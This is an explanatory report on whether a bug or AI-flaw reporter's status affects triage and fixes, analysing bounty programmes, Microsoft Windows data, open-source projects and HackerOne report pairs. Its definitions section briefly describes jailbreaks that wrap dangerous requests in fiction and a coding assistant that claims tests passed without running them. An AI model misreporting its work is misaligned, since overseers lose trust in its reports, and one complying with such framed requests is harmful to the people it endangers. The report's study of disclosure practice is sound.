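# How a reporter's status affects whether flaws in AI systems get fixed

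## From finding a flaw to fixing it: where the reporter's standing can matter

Companies test their artificial intelligence (AI) systems before release, but outsiders keep finding flaws for as long as the systems are in use. Security professionals, academics, students and ordinary users notice that a chatbot leaks private data, gives dangerous instructions or gives false accounts of its own work, and some of them tell the company. Whether the company then fixes the flaw depends on the content of the report. It may also depend on the reporter's status, meaning what the company knows, if anything, about their employer, degree, following or earlier finds. Most of the evidence about the effects of status comes from software security, where companies have long dealt with reports from strangers. Netscape began paying for such reports in 1995 (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023, *Bug Hunters'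 Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*), and AI companies have adopted much of the same procedure and terminology.

A *flaw* is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied safety or security policy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition in its survey of reporting forms. A chatbot that gives harmful advice to someone in a mental-health crisis has a flaw, even if nobody attacked it. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training or filters should prevent, such as a request for poison recipes in the form of a bedtime story. *Misaligned behaviour* is conduct that the developer did not intend and that arises without an attack, such as a coding assistant reporting that all tests passed when it never ran them.

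A *bug bounty* is a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's programmes paid 632 people in 68 countries in 2023. A *disclosure policy* sets out how to report flaws, which flaws count and what reporters may do. It might tell testers to stop as soon as they reach another customer's data. The *scope* is the list of systems and flaw types that a programme accepts reports about. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Palo Alto Software, which accepts reports about its LivePlan site but excludes its Mplans site. In *coordinated disclosure*, the reporter tells the vendor privately and publishes after an agreed time, say ninety days. If the flaw affects several vendors, a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) can pass the warning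 on to them.

### Five stages

A student might discover that a company's chatbot will explain how to make a dangerous chemical if the request is written as a scene in a play. Five stages would follow: testing the system, finding where to report the flaw, triage (the first sorting of reports), repair, and credit or payment.

**Testing.** To learn whether the trick is reliable, the student has to repeat it many times, which may look like abuse to the company. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which, read broadly, covers much honest testing. Researchers also fear losing their accounts, which they need for other work. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), developers' documentation often expressed support for independent research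 without stating when testing would break the rules. It also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, so the risk may have been smaller than researchers feared. A professor with a university's lawyers and a contact inside the company presumably has less to worry about than a student with one account.

Akgul and colleagues interviewed 24 bug hunters, 16 of whom thought it risky to work without a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and within the rules. Yet the 159 hunters in the accompanying survey ranked legal threats second from last among 16 challenges. Both samples include only people who already hunt bugs, so they leave out anyone the law deterred altogether. Counts of rejected reports also leave out the reports those people never wrote.

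**Finding a channel.** Bounty platforms such as HackerOne, which connect companies with bug hunters, host both public programmes and private ones that require an invitation. In *The View from the Other Side*, an account of work as a HackerOne security analyst, Pohekar confirms that reputation gives top researchers priority for these invitations, and calls this fair because they have put in the hours. Nine of Akgul's interviewees said private programmes have fewer competitors, while three found them just as crowded. The student has no invitation and must look for a public form. There may be no paid channel at all for a jailbreak, since Longpre and Appel note that AI developers' bounties often cover only security flaws.

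At triage, the people who receive a report decide whether to believe it. On HackerOne's managed programmes, analysts check each report, remove duplicates and reports that do not apply, and pass the valid ones to the company. At Google, security engineers weigh the quality of the report and the severity and impact of the flaw. Neither account lists the sender's name as a criterion, and Pohekar writes that analysts try to be objective. However, nine of Akgul's interviewees said that bug hunters without a reputation are not, or would not be, taken seriously.

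If they are right, newcomers face a circular problem, because they need a reputation to help their reports through triage but can only build one by having reports triaged. HackerOne adds seven points to a hunter's reputation when a company resolves a report, and deducts five when the report does not apply and ten when it is spam. The score is a running total of these decisions, so a newcomer has no record to draw on.

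Even when everyone believes a report, fixing the flaw competes with other work for engineers' time. The reporter's status can give the fix higher priority, because a reporter whom journalists follow can make delay embarrassing in a way that a student with forty followers can't.

**Credit or payment.** Google publishes a table of maximum rewards, but its reviewers set the actual sum and adjust it for things such as the quality of the report, which leaves room for judgement. The order of review matters too. *A Deep Dive* (Ayala and colleagues, 2024), a study of how open-source maintainers handle bounty reports, describes several people reporting the same vulnerability, some in more detail than others. The bounty went to the first valid report that the maintainers reviewed, which one maintainer thought was unfair to the hunter with the better report. Under such a rule, a triager who opens familiar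 names first can decide who earns the money, even if they judge every report correctly. Credit then adds to the reporter's status when they submit their next report, though the hunters in Akgul's survey ranked reputation ninth among ten benefits of the work, far below money and learning.

### Accepted is not the same as fixed

Accepting a report and fixing the system can each happen without the other. Most reports to Google generate no "product bug", the ticket that goes to a product team, while some generate several. On HackerOne, a company can still close a report that has passed triage, perhaps because it already knew of the problem. It may also mark a report "Informative", meaning the contents are useful but call for no security action.

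Companies also sometimes fix a flaw without accepting the report. Pohekar describes flaws that disappeared before an analyst looked at them, so the reports were marked "Informative" unless the company acknowledged the change. One of Akgul's interviewees accused companies of fixing the bug, lowering its severity rating, paying less than expected and then no longer replying. A study that counts only accepted reports would record some cases as failures even though users got a safer product.

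A jailbreak is harder to fix, and to confirm as fixed, than a conventional software bug, which often sits in identifiable code that a good patch can correct for every input that reaches it. The student's play is one of countless inputs that can produce the same behaviour. The company can train the model to refuse that scene or add a filter that catches its wording, but the request may still succeed as a poem, in another language or split across several messages. A model can also refuse a prompt nine times and comply on the tenth, so Longpre and Appel recommend that reporters state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. If the company reruns the original prompt once and the model refuses, that is weak evidence that the flaw is gone.

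### Status as evidence and status bias

A triager may be acting sensibly in using a reporter's record to estimate, before reading a report closely, how likely it is to be valid. This is *status as evidence*, and industry groups have recommended it. *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* (Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues, 2016) cites guidance that web hosts should consider the reputation of whoever reports a hacked site, and the Dutch internet provider KPN had a formal category of "trusted complainers". *Status bias*, by contrast, means treating two equally good reports differently because of who sent them.

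Some invented numbers show where one ends and the other begins. Suppose that six in ten reports from veterans prove valid and one in ten from newcomers. These shares are the two groups' base rates. A veteran and a newcomer send in the same text, and text this convincing is three times as common among valid reports as among invalid ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by three:

- for the veteran, 6 to 4 becomes 18 to 4, a probability of 82 per cent;
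- for the newcomer, 1 to 9 becomes 3 to 9, or 25 per cent.

A triager with one hour left is right to open the veteran's report. The next morning, the triager follows the steps in both reports, and both sets work. If steps work 200 times as often for valid reports as for invalid ones, the probability of being valid rises to 99.9 per cent for the veteran's report and 98.5 per cent for the newcomer's. The reporter's name now makes almost no difference, so accepting only the veteran's report would be bias. It would also be bias to overestimate how much worse newcomers' reports are from the start.

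If newcomers' reports are valid less often, giving them lower priority is what economists call statistical discrimination. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of a firm that cannot tell which employees will leave and uses sex as a proxy, because women on average leave more often. This may be profitable for the firm, but it penalises every woman who would have stayed. Similarly, a triager's rule can be right on average but leave a newcomer's valid report at the bottom of the queue, and the flaw open, for weeks.

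### Why a raw gap in acceptance rates settles little

A platform could accept 58 per cent of veterans' reports and 22 per cent of newcomers' while treating both groups equally. Suppose triagers accept 70 per cent of reports about serious flaws and 10 per cent of reports about trivial ones, whoever sends them. If 80 per cent of veterans' reports concern serious flaws but only 20 per cent of newcomers' do, the overall acceptance rates will be 58 and 22 per cent. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes this problem, called omitted-variable bias, which can affect any comparison of decision rates between groups.

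A reporter's reputation correlates with the type of flaw they report. When Google raised its top rewards by about 200 per cent in July 2024, Wang and colleagues found that veteran reporters turned towards higher-value targets. Reputation plausibly also correlates with the quality of the report, since experienced reporters know what a triager needs.

The channel used to report a flaw can also have a large effect by itself. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) describes a randomised experiment with 1,359 German website operators, in which letters raised the share who fixed an information leak by up to 25 percentage points over emails. A well-known researcher who can contact an engineer directly may get a quick repair because of that route. Adjusting for the channel can help isolate the effect of status, but it can also hide that effect, because the researcher may have got the engineer's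 address through their status.

Comparing the share of accepted reports that proved real can also mislead. A triager might accept every report with at least a 60 per cent chance of being valid, the cut-off that *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) uses in a toy example about hiring. Veterans' accepted reports might cluster around a 95 per cent chance and newcomers' around 70. An auditor would see that veterans' accepted reports prove real more often and wrongly conclude that the triager held veterans to a higher standard. Reports that only just passed would be better evidence of the standard applied, but they are hard to identify from outside.

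### Equal reports, different senders

A cleaner method is to send the same report under different names. Researchers have done this with warnings to website owners, and the results suggest that the reporter's status doesn't always matter.

Çetin and colleagues sent notices about 240 infected websites in the winter of 2014–15. The notices differed only in the sender's address and a link to an advice page. The sender was an unknown individual with a Gmail account, Delft University of Technology or StopBadware, an established anti-malware organisation. In the larger of two rounds, recipients cleaned 49 per cent of the sites within 16 days when the notice came from the individual, 44 per cent when it came from the university and 48 per cent when it came from StopBadware, compared with 26 per cent where nobody had sent a notice. StopBadware did better in the smaller round, 81 per cent against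 70 for the individual, but with about twenty sites in each group the difference was not statistically significant.

A larger trial did find some movement. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, wrote to more than 4,000 operators about a privacy fault in their use of Google Analytics. After the first message, the fault remained on these shares of sites:

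| What varied | Share of sites still unfixed |
|---|---|
| Sender | university law group 55.0%, private citizen 59.9%, university computer scientists 61.4% |
| Channel | letter 55.6%, email 66.3% |
| Framing | legal duty with a fine 50.1%, legal duty 56.6%, privacy 69.6% |

The sender made the smallest difference of the three factors. The private citizen did no worse than the computer scientists, who had relevant expertise and a university affiliation. The lawyers did best, perhaps because recipients worried about legal trouble when a law group wrote to them about data protection, rather than because they found the lawyers more believable.

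Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, compared a university, hosting companies and the German government's computer emergency team as senders of 581 notices about hacked websites. They found no significant difference among the three, although the hosts wrote to their own customers, so senders were not assigned fully at random. Eight weeks later, 58 per cent of the sites were still compromised. Some owners had mistaken the notices for spam. One remarked that someone who sells cakes online would never have heard of the emergency team, and a sender's status can help only if the recipient recognises the sender's name.

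Shopkeepers answering an unexpected email are in a different position from professional triagers who can see a reputation score, so these null results do not carry over directly to bounty programmes or AI companies. Swapping the names also cannot show why reporters are treated differently. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) notes that unequal replies to fictitious job applications reveal unequal treatment but do not prove that the employer is biased. Similarly, a triager who prefers the veteran's copy of a report may be using the veteran's record as evidence. An experimenter could test this by varying the strength of the proof along with the name. If the gap closes once the report contains steps anyone can reproduce, that suggests the triager was relying on the record as evidence, whereas a gap that persists suggests bias.

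The reverse design sends the same person's report to different recipients. It suits jailbreaks well, because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models. If a student sends one report to four developers and two of them fix the flaw, the student's record and the quality of the writing can't explain the difference, because they were the same in all four cases. Differences in scope, staffing or the models themselves might explain it. If the two developers that fixed the flaw were also the two where somebody knew the student's name, status becomes a serious possibility, though four companies are far too few to confirm it.

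## Microsoft Windows: whose bug reports were fixed

*Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed* (Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2010) had one main finding about reporters, which was that Microsoft more often fixed Windows bugs reported by people with good track records. Researchers can seldom swap the names on reports inside a large software company, but this study could use records of who reported each bug and whether it was fixed. It identified characteristics associated with fixes in Windows Vista, then tested how well they predicted which Windows 7 bugs were fixed. It also included a survey of 358 Microsoft employees who had been involved in Windows bugs. The study covered bugs of every kind, not only security flaws, and many of the people involved worked for Microsoft, so it is more about standing inside a company than about strangers.

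### A score built from past fixes

Guo and colleagues gave each reporter a score, which changed as Microsoft dealt with their reports:

reputation = past bugs opened and fixed ÷ (past bugs opened + 1)

To "open" a bug means to file a report about it. Three cases show how the formula works:

- a newcomer has opened nothing, so the score is 0 ÷ 1 = 0;
- someone with one fix from one report scores 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5;
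- someone with 100 fixes from 100 reports scores 100 ÷ 101, or about 0.99.

Without the extra one in the denominator, someone whose only report was fixed would have the same perfect score as someone who had a hundred reports fixed out of a hundred, and a newcomer would have no score. Unlike HackerOne's running total of points, the score is a rate, so a person who files thousands of reports and has half of them fixed stays near 0.5.

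The formula gives someone who has filed 20 reports without a single fix a score of 0 ÷ 21, or zero, the same as a newcomer. Yet in the Vista data, first-time reporters did better than people with poor records, so the score understates newcomers' chances.

### How much reputation counted

Guo and colleagues used logistic regression to compare reputation with other influences. This method estimates how each factor changes the odds that a bug gets fixed when the other factors in the model stay the same. The odds are the chance that the bug gets fixed divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50 per cent chance means odds of 1. Each one-unit increase in a factor adds that factor's coefficient, *b*, to the natural logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *b*.

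The coefficient for the reporter's reputation was 2.19. Suppose one reporter has had 40 of 99 bugs fixed, for a score of 0.4, and another has had 80 of 99 fixed, for a score of 0.8. The difference of 0.4 adds 2.19 × 0.4 = 0.876 to the logarithm of the odds of a fix, which multiplies the odds by *e*^0.876, or about 2.4. If the first reporter's next bug has a 50 per cent chance of being fixed (odds of 1 to 1), the second reporter's has odds of 2.4 to 1, or a 71 per cent chance.

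The same calculation gives the effects of the other labels a report could carry. The 50 per cent starting point is an assumption, chosen to make the effects easy to compare.

| Difference between two reports | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a fix, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter's reputation 0.8 instead of 0.4 | 2.19 per unit | 2.40 | 71% |
| Temporary employee | −0.12 | 0.89 | 47% |
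| Customer | −0.35 | 0.70 | 41% |
| Internal user | −0.45 | 0.64 | 39% |

A reporter's reputation mattered far more than whether they were a temporary employee. A drop in reputation of about 0.05 would cancel out the difference between a permanent and a temporary employee. The gain in percentage points from a better reputation depends on the bug's initial chance of being fixed. An 80 per cent chance would rise only to about 91 per cent with the better reporter, although the odds would still multiply by 2.4.

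Before any adjustment, Microsoft fixed bugs reported by temporary staff 0.84 times as often as those reported by permanent staff. If half of the permanent staff's reports led to fixes, 42 per cent of the temporary staff's would at that ratio, compared with 47 per cent using the adjusted coefficient. Other factors in the model therefore account for much of the gap. This doesn't rule out bias, because one of those factors is reputation, and temporary staff would have low reputation scores if engineers had neglected their first reports.

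The survey offers more direct evidence that people at Microsoft considered who had reported a bug. Employees said that the reporter's seniority and interpersonal skills, neither of which is in the formula, influenced whether a bug got fixed. One respondent described distrust of reports from people they did not know. These answers show that some engineers took the reporter's identity into account, but not how often it changed whether a bug that deserved a fix got one.

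### Better reporters or better reports

Guo and colleagues did not control for the quality of the reports, which is the main difficulty in reading the 2.19 as an effect of status. People with high scores may have written better reports. Many people lack the skill to write a useful one. In *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2010) surveyed 466 developers and reporters and found a mismatch between what developers expected and what reporters provided. A tester who has learned what developers need will keep providing it, and their score will rise even if nobody looks at who filed the reports.

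Differences in bug type can mislead here too, as they can in a raw comparison of acceptance rates. If Microsoft fixes 80 per cent of file system bugs and 40 per cent of desktop icon bugs, testers who specialise in one or the other will have scores near 0.8 or 0.4, and those scores will predict whether the bugs they report next get fixed. A regression can remove this effect only if it controls for the part of Windows where the bug lies, or for something closely related to it.

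The lower odds for customers also have an explanation unrelated to their status. Customers' reports were often duplicates of known bugs or hard to reproduce. An engineer who can't reproduce a crash has little to work with, even if the customer is right about it.

Bug reports from internal users, meaning Microsoft employees who reported problems from their own use of Windows, were slightly less likely to be fixed than reports from customers. The order of the coefficients therefore does not support the idea that outsiders did badly because they were outsiders, since sharing an employer with the engineers should then have helped internal users. Paying customers may, however, have a kind of status that a colleague in another department lacks.

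Distance may matter too. Guo and colleagues found that Microsoft fixed bugs more often when the people handling them were on the same team and worked near one another. A reporter down the corridor can show an engineer the crash and answer questions within minutes, an advantage that comes more from access than from reputation.

The score is still useful for prediction. Guo and colleagues trained a model on Vista and applied it to Windows 7. Of the bugs it marked as likely to be fixed, 68 per cent were fixed (its precision), and it identified 64 per cent of all the bugs that Microsoft fixed (its recall). They suggested that engineers could use such a model to decide which bugs to look at first. People with low scores could then face the same problem as newcomers to bug bounties, unable to improve their records because their reports are looked at last.

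### The open-source test of 2011

A year later, Bhattacharya and Neamtiu reported in *Bug-fix Time Prediction Models* that they could not find the Windows pattern in open-source software, which volunteers and companies develop in public. They studied 512,474 bug reports from five projects: the web browsers Firefox and Chrome, the email program Thunderbird, the internet suite Seamonkey and the programming tool Eclipse. For each project, they correlated the reporters' reputations with the percentage of their bugs that developers eventually fixed. The correlations ranged from 0.02 in Eclipse to 0.15 in Chrome, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. They concluded that each bug received equal attention regardless of who had opened it.

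There is good reason to doubt that the two studies measured the same thing, so this finding may not contradict the Windows study as directly as it appears to. If it does, a plausible explanation is that one study looked at a company and the other at a volunteer community.

Logistic regression fits a curve, but the Windows curve is nearly straight over the range of possible scores. If a bug from someone with a score of 0 had a 25 per cent chance of being fixed, a coefficient of 2.19 would give about 50 per cent at a score of 0.5 and 75 per cent at a score of 1. A linear test would easily detect that increase, so the use of a straight line would not explain a failure to find it.

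The definition of reputation is a more serious problem. Bhattacharya and Neamtiu printed the same formula as Guo and colleagues, and compared each reporter's score with the share of that reporter's bugs that got fixed. Under that formula, the two numbers are almost the same. A reporter with 20 fixes from 40 reports has a share of 50 per cent and a score of 0.49, and one with 5 from 50 has a share of 10 per cent and a score of 0.10. The arithmetic alone should make the correlation across reporters close to 1, regardless of how triagers regard them. A correlation of 0.02 suggests that at least one of the two quantities was not calculated as described.

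The score may have counted only bugs that people had both reported and fixed themselves, since the paper describes the Windows result as being about developers "successful in fixing bugs she/he has reported in the past". If so, an excellent tester who never wrote a patch would score zero. The percentage of bugs fixed also looks strange. Its axis in the charts stops at 0.6 per cent for Eclipse and 8 per cent for Firefox, yet Eclipse's developers fixed 65 per cent of the reports they had resolved by 2012, according to *Categorizing Bugs with Social Networks* (Zanetti, Scholtes and colleagues, 2013). The charts may show each person's share of all the project's fixes.

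Bhattacharya and Neamtiu also concluded that reputation had no influence on how long a fix took, but their figures don't consistently support this. The correlation between reputation and repair time was almost zero in Firefox but 0.33 in Thunderbird and 0.48 in Eclipse, where reporters with higher scores tended to wait longer. They treated a correlation of 0.53 between repair time and the number of developers in Eclipse as a real relationship, which makes it hard to dismiss 0.48. People with high scores may have reported harder bugs, but the test can't show whether this explains the longer waits because it didn't control for severity or anything else.

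### Later studies of reporters' records

*A conceptual replication study on bugs that get fixed* (Wang and Kagdi, 2018) examined four open-source projects, using a design closer to that of the Windows study. The factors that most affected whether a bug was fixed were the reporter's reputation, the reputation of the developer assigned to it and the number of comments. This result is a better guide than the null result of 2011, and it suggests that the association was not unique to Microsoft. However, the number of comments depends partly on how much attention a report gets, so some of the effect of a well-known reporter may have been attributed to comments instead.

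The same research began as a master's thesis, *What makes bugs get fixed in open source software?* (Wang, 2016), which also tried to predict fixes from words alone. A model based on titles, descriptions and comments had better recall, and a better combined score for recall and precision, than the one based on reputation and similar features. The comparison is a little unfair because people add comments after a report arrives, but it fits the view that much of the information is in the text.

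Some of the association comes from people who fix bugs as well as report them. *An Empirical Study of Bug Fixing Rate*, by Zou, Xia and colleagues, examined Eclipse and Mozilla year by year using rank correlation. Reporters who fixed more bugs also had a larger share of their own reports fixed, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.53 in Eclipse and around 0.6 or higher in Mozilla from 1999 to 2002. The number of reports a person had filed was more weakly correlated with that share, and in some years the two were not correlated at all. Experience in reporting therefore seems to matter less than being a developer.

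A developer may write better reports, be more trusted by colleagues, or fix the bug themselves without waiting. *Bug Analysis Towards Bug Resolution Time Prediction* (2024) found signs of self-repair in ONAP, an open-source project for running telecoms networks, where assigning a bug to its own reporter significantly affected how the work went. Among top-priority bugs there, the median repair time was 15 times shorter for the fastest reporter's bugs than for the slowest reporter's. In the next priority class, it was 35 times shorter. Comparing the two extremes exaggerates the reporter's role, because some people will come first or last by luck.

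Zou and colleagues left out anyone who filed fewer than ten reports in a year, so their figures don't cover newcomers. Zanetti and colleagues included occasional reporters. They used 715,692 reports from four projects to map each community's network month by month, linking two people when one assigned a bug to the other or added the other to a bug's update list. They checked whether each reporter had belonged to the largest connected group in the month before the report.

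| Project | Bug fixed | Valid, but developers chose not to fix it | Not a real bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 53.9% | 37.7% | 11.2% |
| Thunderbird | 47.4% | 18.2% | 8.6% |
| Eclipse | 64.0% | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| NetBeans | 65.0% | 51.6% | 46.7% |

The percentages are the shares of reporters who belonged to the main group. The first two columns are the most useful to compare, because in both cases the developers agreed that the bug was real and could reproduce it. Well-connected people were more common among those whose bugs got fixed, which a difference in validity can't explain. Other differences between the bugs still could, since developers decline to fix valid bugs that are low priority or that they lack the resources to fix. Zanetti and colleagues acknowledged that connections might give reporters both the knowledge to write better reports and more attention from others.

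Their finer measure of connection gives people more weight for links to other well-connected people. By that measure, the reporters of fixed bugs were more central than other reporters in three of the projects but less central in Eclipse. The size and even the direction of the advantage can depend on the community and on how researchers define standing.

Only 21 per cent of the Firefox reports in the test were valid. A classifier that used only the reporter's connections in the network selected a set in which 82.5 per cent were valid, but it missed more than half of all the valid reports. Zanetti and colleagues suggested moving doubtful reports to a separate queue for moderation. If Firefox had used this classifier to fill the queue, most of its valid reports would have ended up there, many of them from people with few connections.

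Reading the report helps to reduce that loss. In *Chaff from the wheat*, Fan, Xia and colleagues (2020) built a classifier that combined 33 features of 560,697 reports, including the text, its readability and completeness, and the reporter's experience and connections. It did significantly better than two classifiers that used features from Zanetti and colleagues. The text and the reporter's experience mattered most in separating valid from invalid reports, which supports using the reporter's record as evidence alongside the content.

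Researchers continue to build reporters' histories into such tools. *Bug Priority Change Prediction* (2025), a study of Apache software, bases its predictions partly on the priorities of a reporter's earlier bugs and on how often and how far those priorities later changed. Its model weights each earlier bug, on the grounds that a reporter's professional knowledge changes over time. A first-time reporter has no history, so the model has to rely on the project, the comments and the bug itself.

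## HackerOne: similar reports, different outcomes

The Windows study did not control for what the reports contained. Zheng and colleagues tried to, using data from HackerOne. They looked for pairs of reports that read almost alike but had different outcomes, then compared the two reporters' reputation scores. They found that the report that did better usually came from the reporter with the higher score, and concluded that reviewers tend to be more lenient towards people with high reputations.

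The data consisted of 9,942 reports that hunters and companies had chosen to publish, from 316 programmes. Companies had marked 8,542 of them "Resolved", meaning they had accepted the flaw as real and fixed it. The other 1,400 counted as invalid. Some of these were spam or could not be reproduced, but others were marked "Informative".

### How HackerOne awards reputation points

Every hunter starts with 100 points. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, the score then changes as companies deal with the hunter's reports, though it can't fall below zero.

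| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Company triages or resolves the report | +7 |
| Duplicate of a resolved report, sent before that report became public | +2 |
| Informative | 0 |
| Not Applicable, or a duplicate of a report that was already public | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |
| Bounty, depending on its size | +10 to +50 |

HackerOne awards the seven points at triage and takes them back if the company later closes the report as anything other than resolved. The points for a bounty depend on how it compares with the programme's other payments. If a programme pays $500 on average, with a standard deviation of $300, a bounty of $800 earns 50 points, $600 earns 25, $300 earns 15 and $100 earns 10. The $800 bounty therefore earns about as many points as seven resolved reports to a programme that pays nothing.

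HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* describes two people, Alice and Bob, who have the same score of 141 points, although Alice averages 4.6 points per report and Bob only 2.09. HackerOne introduced this average, which it calls Signal, because, as its *Expanding Reputation* admits, the older score sometimes let the number of reports obscure their quality. Zheng and colleagues compared hunters by the older score, so one could rank higher simply by having sent in many more reports.

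Triagers can see all these numbers. HackerOne's *Report components* explains that hovering over the hunter's name beside a report shows their reputation and Signal. According to *Introducing Reputation*, HackerOne created the reputation score partly to bring good reports to security teams' attention faster. Some projects, such as Node.js, also use Signal to decide who may report at all (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). A triager who opens a veteran's report first is using the score as HackerOne intended, but Zheng and colleagues asked whether reputation still affects the decision once someone has read the report.

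### The 259 pairs

To find similar reports, Zheng and colleagues used a language model that converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A pair had to meet four conditions:

- both reports concerned the same class of weakness, such as information disclosure;
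- their similarity was at least 0.8;
- their outcomes differed;
- neither was a duplicate.

From best to worst, the possible outcomes were Resolved, Informative, Not Applicable and Spam.

The search produced 259 pairs. The reporter with the higher reputation score got the better outcome in 155 of them (59.85 per cent), and the reporter with the lower score did in 66 (25.48 per cent). The scores were equal in the remaining 38 (14.67 per cent). Excluding these ties, the reporter with the higher score did better in 70 per cent of pairs.

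If each of the 221 untied pairs had been decided by a coin toss, a split this uneven would almost never occur. But the pairs may not be independent. The method selects several of the closest matches for each report, so one resolved report by a famous hunter could appear in many pairs.

Zheng and colleagues checked a sample of the information-disclosure pairs by hand and confirmed that the two reports in each pair described essentially the same issue. But the same issue can deserve different decisions depending on where it occurs. In one of their examples, a report used a short description and a screenshot to show that a website revealed the location of its files. The reviewer marked the report Informative because the site was out of scope, although the problem was real. An almost identical report about the same leak on a site within scope could have led to a fix.

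Excluding duplicates makes this kind of mismatch more likely. When two people report the same flaw to the same company, the company normally marks the later report as a duplicate, so the pair is excluded. Most of the remaining pairs therefore probably concern different companies, or different parts of one company's systems.

### Two reports of clickjacking

The pair of reports that Zheng and colleagues present in most detail has this problem. Both concern clickjacking, in which an attacker makes a real website invisible and places it over a decoy page. A visitor who tries to press "Play" on the decoy may instead press a button on the real site that deletes their account. Websites can prevent this by sending browsers an instruction called X-Frame-Options, which stops other sites from embedding their pages.

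Both hunters had found a site that did not send the instruction, and they demonstrated the attack with nearly identical code. *Palo Alto Software* (2019) was by paramdham, who had a reputation of 8,342, and the company fixed the flaw. *Kubernetes* (2020) was by hackerboy404, who had a reputation of 44. It went to an open-source project that makes software for running applications across many computers, and the reviewer marked it Informative because the attack could not change anything sensitive.

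The difference between the two sites is enough to explain the decisions. The first report was about Outpost, a product for which people could create accounts, according to Palo Alto Software's disclosure policy. The earliest published version of that policy, dated three months after the report, does not exclude clickjacking. The second report was about kubernetes.io, the project's public website, which is mostly documentation. HackerOne's *Core Ineligible Findings*, its standard list of reports that programmes should normally close as invalid, includes clickjacking on pages with no sensitive actions. GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* has a similar rule for static sites where nobody logs in. Under such rules, the two reports would deserve different outcomes even if the same person had sent both.

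Different people also made the decisions, under different rules. Kubernetes (2020) announced that HackerOne's staff would be the first to assess reports to its bounty programme. The January 2020 Kubernetes policy put documentation in the lowest of three reward tiers, which paid $2,500 for a critical flaw, compared with $10,000 for one in the core software.

It is also unclear what reputations the triagers saw. The reports date from September 2019 and March 2020, but Zheng and colleagues took the scores from the hunters' public profiles for a paper published in November 2025. The hunter with 8,342 points would have needed about 145 resolved reports to reach that score, even if every one won the largest bounty bonus, and may have done much of that work after the report in the study. Newcomers start with 100 points, so the hunter with 44 was not a newcomer by the time of the study. They had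 lost 56 more points than they had gained, but this could have happened before or after the Kubernetes report.

### When the outcome changes the score

Taking reputation from current profiles is a problem for the whole set of pairs, because each score already includes the result of the report being compared. Two newcomers might each send the same report to a different company, and one company might resolve it while the other closes it as Not Applicable. Even if neither triager looked at the names, the newcomers would now have 107 and 95 points. The study would count this pair, and every pair like it, as one in which the person with the higher reputation did better. A bounty would widen the difference to between 22 and 62 points.

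Gaining seven points or losing five makes no practical difference to hunters who have thousands. The size of the problem therefore depends on how many of the 259 pairs involved people with short records, which Zheng and colleagues do not report.

They also treated missing scores as zero. A new hunter would have to send 20 Not Applicable reports in a row to fall to zero, so the rule ranks anyone with a missing score below every newcomer. This would exaggerate the advantage of a high reputation if people whose reports failed were more likely to leave HackerOne and lose their profiles, but understate it if scores were missing mostly for people whose reports succeeded. Some of the 38 ties may be pairs in which both scores were missing or one person wrote both reports.

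HackerOne keeps a log of each hunter's reputation history, so it could correct the timing. A repeat of the comparison could then use the score each hunter had when they submitted the report, as the Windows study did.

### Reports that a classifier rejected

Zheng and colleagues also looked for leniency without using pairs. They trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, on 7,953 of the reports to predict whether reviewers had accepted a report. They then tested this classifier on the other 1,989, split into two halves at the median reporter reputation. Among the reports that the classifier rejected, reviewers had accepted 59.26 per cent of those from the high-reputation half and 31.21 per cent of those from the low-reputation half. Zheng and colleagues took the gap as a sign that reviewers are more lenient with trusted reporters when a report is weak.

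The classifier identified only 42.5 per cent of the invalid reports, and humans had accepted about four in ten of the reports it rejected. The comparison would be flawed even with a better classifier, because it does not account for how often humans accepted reports from each half overall.

The paper does not state those two base rates, but its error rates are enough to calculate them. In the high-reputation half, the classifier rejected 3.5 per cent of the reports that humans had accepted and 30.6 per cent of those that humans had rejected. If humans accepted a share *a* of all the reports in this half, their share of acceptances among the classifier's rejects should be:

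0.035*a* ÷ (0.035*a* + 0.306(1 − *a*))

Setting this equal to 0.5926 gives *a* = 0.927, so humans accepted about 92.7 per cent of the reports from the high-reputation half. For the low-reputation half, the two error rates are 5.6 and 46.6 per cent, and the same calculation gives an acceptance rate of about 79.1 per cent.

The next table applies these rates to 1,000 reports from each half. The last column shows what would happen if humans accepted the low half's reports as often as the high half's, while the classifier's error rates for the low half stayed the same.

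| Per 1,000 reports | High reputation | Low reputation | Low reputation with the high half's base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans accepted | 927 | 791 | 927 |
| Humans rejected | 73 | 209 | 73 |
| Humans accepted, classifier rejected | 32 | 44 | 52 |
| Both rejected | 22 | 97 | 34 |
| Share of the classifier's rejects that humans accepted | 59% | 31% | 60% |

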